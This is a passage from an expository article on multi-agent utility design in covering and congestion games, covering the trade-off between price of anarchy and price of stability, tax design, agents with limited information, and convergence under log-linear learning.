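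$$W(v^*) \;\leq\; \sum_{r \text{ covered}} v_r\big[1 + m_r f(m_r) - f(m_r+1)\big] \;\leq\; (1+\chi)\,W(v),$$

where $v$ is the equilibrium and $m_r$ is the number of agents at resource $r$.

Under marginal contribution, $\chi$ is 1, so the price of anarchy is at most 2. Under Gairing's rule, $m f(m) - f(m+1)$ equals $1/(e-1)$ for every $m$, so the bound falls to $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58. Gairing notes that no fast algorithm, even a centralised one, can guarantee a better ratio under standard assumptions about computational complexity.

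Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) proved in *Multiagent Coverage Problems* that the bound $1+\chi$ is exact and that the price of stability is 1 plus the largest value of $(m-1)f(m)$. The table applies both formulas to three rules, with no limit on the number of agents.

| Rule | Share for each of two agents | Share for each of three | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
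| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gairing's rule | 0.42 | 0.25 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Equal shares | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |

Millers who divide the bakers at a location equally follow the equal-shares rule. If the bakers can't move and welfare is the number of bakers served, the millers are playing a covering game. For $m$ millers, the formula gives a price of stability of $2-1/m$, which Krogmann and colleagues also found by a different method. If each miller counted only the bakers that would otherwise have no miller, the price of stability would be 1.

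### Why one rule can't be best for both

Gairing's rule makes the optimum unstable because it rewards agents for covering a resource that others already cover. Suppose ten agents can all cover a common resource worth 1, and each also has a private resource worth 0.064. When all ten cover the common resource, the version of the rule for at most ten agents per resource gives each of them $f(10) = 0.0647$, slightly more than they would get from their private resources. This is the only equilibrium, and its welfare is 1. If nine agents used their private resources, welfare would be 1.576. Under marginal contribution, agents who share the common resource get 0, so nine of them leave and every equilibrium is optimal.

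The share $s=f(2)$ is enough to prove that the two prices conflict. When two agents have private resources worth slightly less than $s$, both choose the common resource. Welfare is 1 instead of almost $1+s$, so the price of stability is at least $1+s$.

A small $s$ avoids this loss but can leave agents stuck in a different poor assignment. Suppose a long row of resources has values $1, 1, s, s^2, s^3, \dots$, and each agent can cover either of two neighbouring resources. If every agent covers the resource on its right, none gains by moving, because each would get the same utility from the one on its left. Welfare is then close to $1/(1-s)$. If all the agents moved one place to the left, they would add the first resource, worth 1, and lose only the last, which is worth almost nothing. This would increase welfare by a factor of about $2-s$.

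The two prices therefore add up to at least 3 under any rule. Ramaswamy and colleagues found the whole trade-off curve. If the designer requires a price of anarchy of at most $A$, where $A$ is between 1.58 and 2, the lowest possible price of stability is

$$1 + \max_{j \geq 2}\;(j-1)\,(j-1)!\left[1-(A-1)\sum_{i=1}^{j-1}\frac{1}{i!}\right].$$

| Price of anarchy at most | Lowest price of stability |
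|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1.59 | 1.46 |
| 1.582 | 1.58 |

When the price of anarchy $A$ is between 1.6 and 2, the formula reduces to $3-A$, so each improvement in the worst equilibrium makes the best one worse by the same amount. Below 1.6, the best equilibrium worsens much faster, and lowering the price of anarchy by the last 0.018 raises the price of stability by 0.18.

### The same conflict in congestion games

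*The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021) proved a similar result for games in which users share resources such as roads and each user's cost rises with the number of users. The designer taxes each resource, and the tax depends only on that resource's cost function. For artificial agents, the designer can include the tax in the cost they minimise, so no money changes hands.

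If costs rise linearly with the number of users, the price of anarchy is 2.5 without taxes. The tax that minimizes the price of anarchy lowers it to 2.012, but the price of stability is then also 2.012. For quadratic costs, both are 5.101 under the corresponding tax. Chandan and colleagues prove that such a tax makes the two prices equal whenever costs are convex and never fall as users are added.

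Only one such tax, apart from rescaling, has a price of stability of 1. It charges each user for the cost they add for others. Suppose the cost of a shared road to each driver equals the number of drivers on it. One driver must use this road, and a second can choose between it and a private road with a cost of 2.1. Without a tax, the second driver stays on the shared road at a cost of 2, and the total cost is 4. The total would be 3.1 if the second driver used the private road. Sharing the road adds 1 to the first driver's cost, so the tax is 1, and the second driver leaves. A lower tax would fail to move some drivers who should leave, and a higher one would move some who should stay.

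Chandan and colleagues also show that, for several common kinds of cost function, some taxes improve one of the two prices without worsening the other, so having no tax is not a good compromise.

### More information removes the conflict

The trade-off in covering games holds when agents know only the values of their own options and how many agents cover each one. Ramaswamy and colleagues show that if agents have one more piece of information, the game can have both a price of anarchy of 1.58 and a price of stability of 1.

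The extra information is the value of the best uncovered resource that a chain of replacements could reach. In a chain, the agent takes over another agent's resource, that agent takes over a third one's, and so on until the last agent covers something new. The agent compares this value with that of the best resource that it could cover and no other agent does. It follows marginal contribution if its own option is at least as good, and Gairing's rule otherwise. At an optimal assignment no chain can raise welfare, so all agents follow marginal contribution and none wants to switch resources.

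This rule solves both earlier examples. When the two sensors are stuck at B and C, the second sensor has only C to itself, but a chain could reach A if that sensor took over B. It therefore follows Gairing's rule, gets 0.46 at B and moves there. The first sensor then moves to A. When all ten agents are at the common resource, no chain leads to anything better than a private resource, so they follow marginal contribution and nine of them leave.

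### What agents must be able to see

An agent can calculate its marginal contribution only if it knows what other agents are doing. In a covering game, it must know whether anyone else covers the resources on its list. In the game with four types, the blue agent must know whether each of its neighbours has another blue neighbour, so it has to see two steps away from its own node and from the empty one.

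*Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) examines what happens when agents can't see everyone's choices. If even one agent can't see one other agent's choice, no rule of this kind can guarantee a price of anarchy below 2 in covering games, so Gairing's 1.58 requires full information. Marginal contribution, calculated from what each agent can see, still guarantees 2 as long as at least one agent in every pair sees the other.

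The guarantee is weaker if several agents can't see any others. If $\kappa$ agents see no others but all the rest can see them, the price of anarchy under marginal contribution is $1+\kappa$, or the total number of agents if that is smaller. With 15 agents, three of whom see no others, it is 4. Singh and Brown prove that no other rule does better, which *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) had found numerically. They also show that the guarantee doesn't depend on who can see whom if each additional agent at a resource adds at least as much value as the one before. In that case, even agents who ignore one another achieve the best possible price of anarchy.

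A blind agent can also make the optimum unstable, as a new example shows. Suppose a blind robot can cover a resource worth 1 or another worth 0.9, and a second robot can cover only the resource worth 1. The blind robot always chooses the resource worth 1, because it can't see that the other robot is already there. The only equilibrium has welfare 1 and the optimum has 1.9, so the price of stability is 1.9, even though both robots maximise their marginal contribution as far as they can see it.

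### Reaching the good equilibrium

A stable optimum is of little use if the agents settle on a different assignment. Under log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its choice. It usually picks the option with the highest utility but occasionally picks a worse one, and it does so less often the more utility it would lose. As these mistakes become rarer, the agents spend almost all their time where the potential function is highest, which is the optimum when each agent's utility is its marginal contribution to welfare.

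For example, the two sensors leave B and C when one of them makes a mistake that lowers its utility by 0.1, but they leave the optimum at A and B only when one makes a mistake that lowers its utility by 1, which happens far less often. Under Gairing's rule, the potential function no longer equals welfare, and learning can't help the ten agents with a common resource because their only equilibrium is the bad one.

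*Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) gives the first bounds for general potential games on how long log-linear learning takes to come close to the highest potential. The bounds hold even if the agents observe their utilities with noise. But log-linear learning must take very long in some covering games, because if it always came close to the optimum quickly, it would beat the limit of 1.58 for fast algorithms.

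Marginal contribution also gives a better guarantee than Gairing's rule when time is short. Konda and colleagues let agents choose in turn, starting with nothing covered. After one round, in which each agent chooses once, welfare under marginal contribution is at least half of the optimum, and it never falls afterwards. Under Gairing's rule, welfare after one round can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum. No rule guarantees more than half of the optimum after any fixed number of rounds.

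The 2024 paper by Konda and colleagues extends this to resources that gain some value from additional agents. If each further agent always adds at least half as much as the first, the best rule for one round guarantees that the optimum is at most 1.33 times the welfare the agents achieve. The best rule for equilibria lowers this bound to 1.23. More rounds don't improve on the guarantee of 1.33 unless the agents reach an equilibrium.

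Recent work also suggests that the worst equilibrium may deserve less weight. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that the equilibria behind the exact price-of-anarchy bounds in congestion games are unstable when agents learn gradually, and that agents reach them from almost no starting point. A designer who gives up the best equilibrium to improve such outcomes may therefore gain little. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) shows how to calculate a bound on the price of anarchy that depends on how strongly the agents collectively prefer their equilibrium choices. In the long row of resources, for example, every agent is exactly indifferent. But the sensors at B and C would each lose by moving, so gradual learning without mistakes would leave them there.

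Learning agents may also fail to settle. Piliouras and colleagues study congestion games with very many agents, where the cost of using a resource grows like the $p$-th power of its number of users. The cost of every equilibrium is at most on the order of $p/\ln p$ times the optimum. But agents who react too strongly to delays can keep switching together between crowded and empty resources, and their average cost is then $2^p$ times the optimum (16 times for $p=4$).
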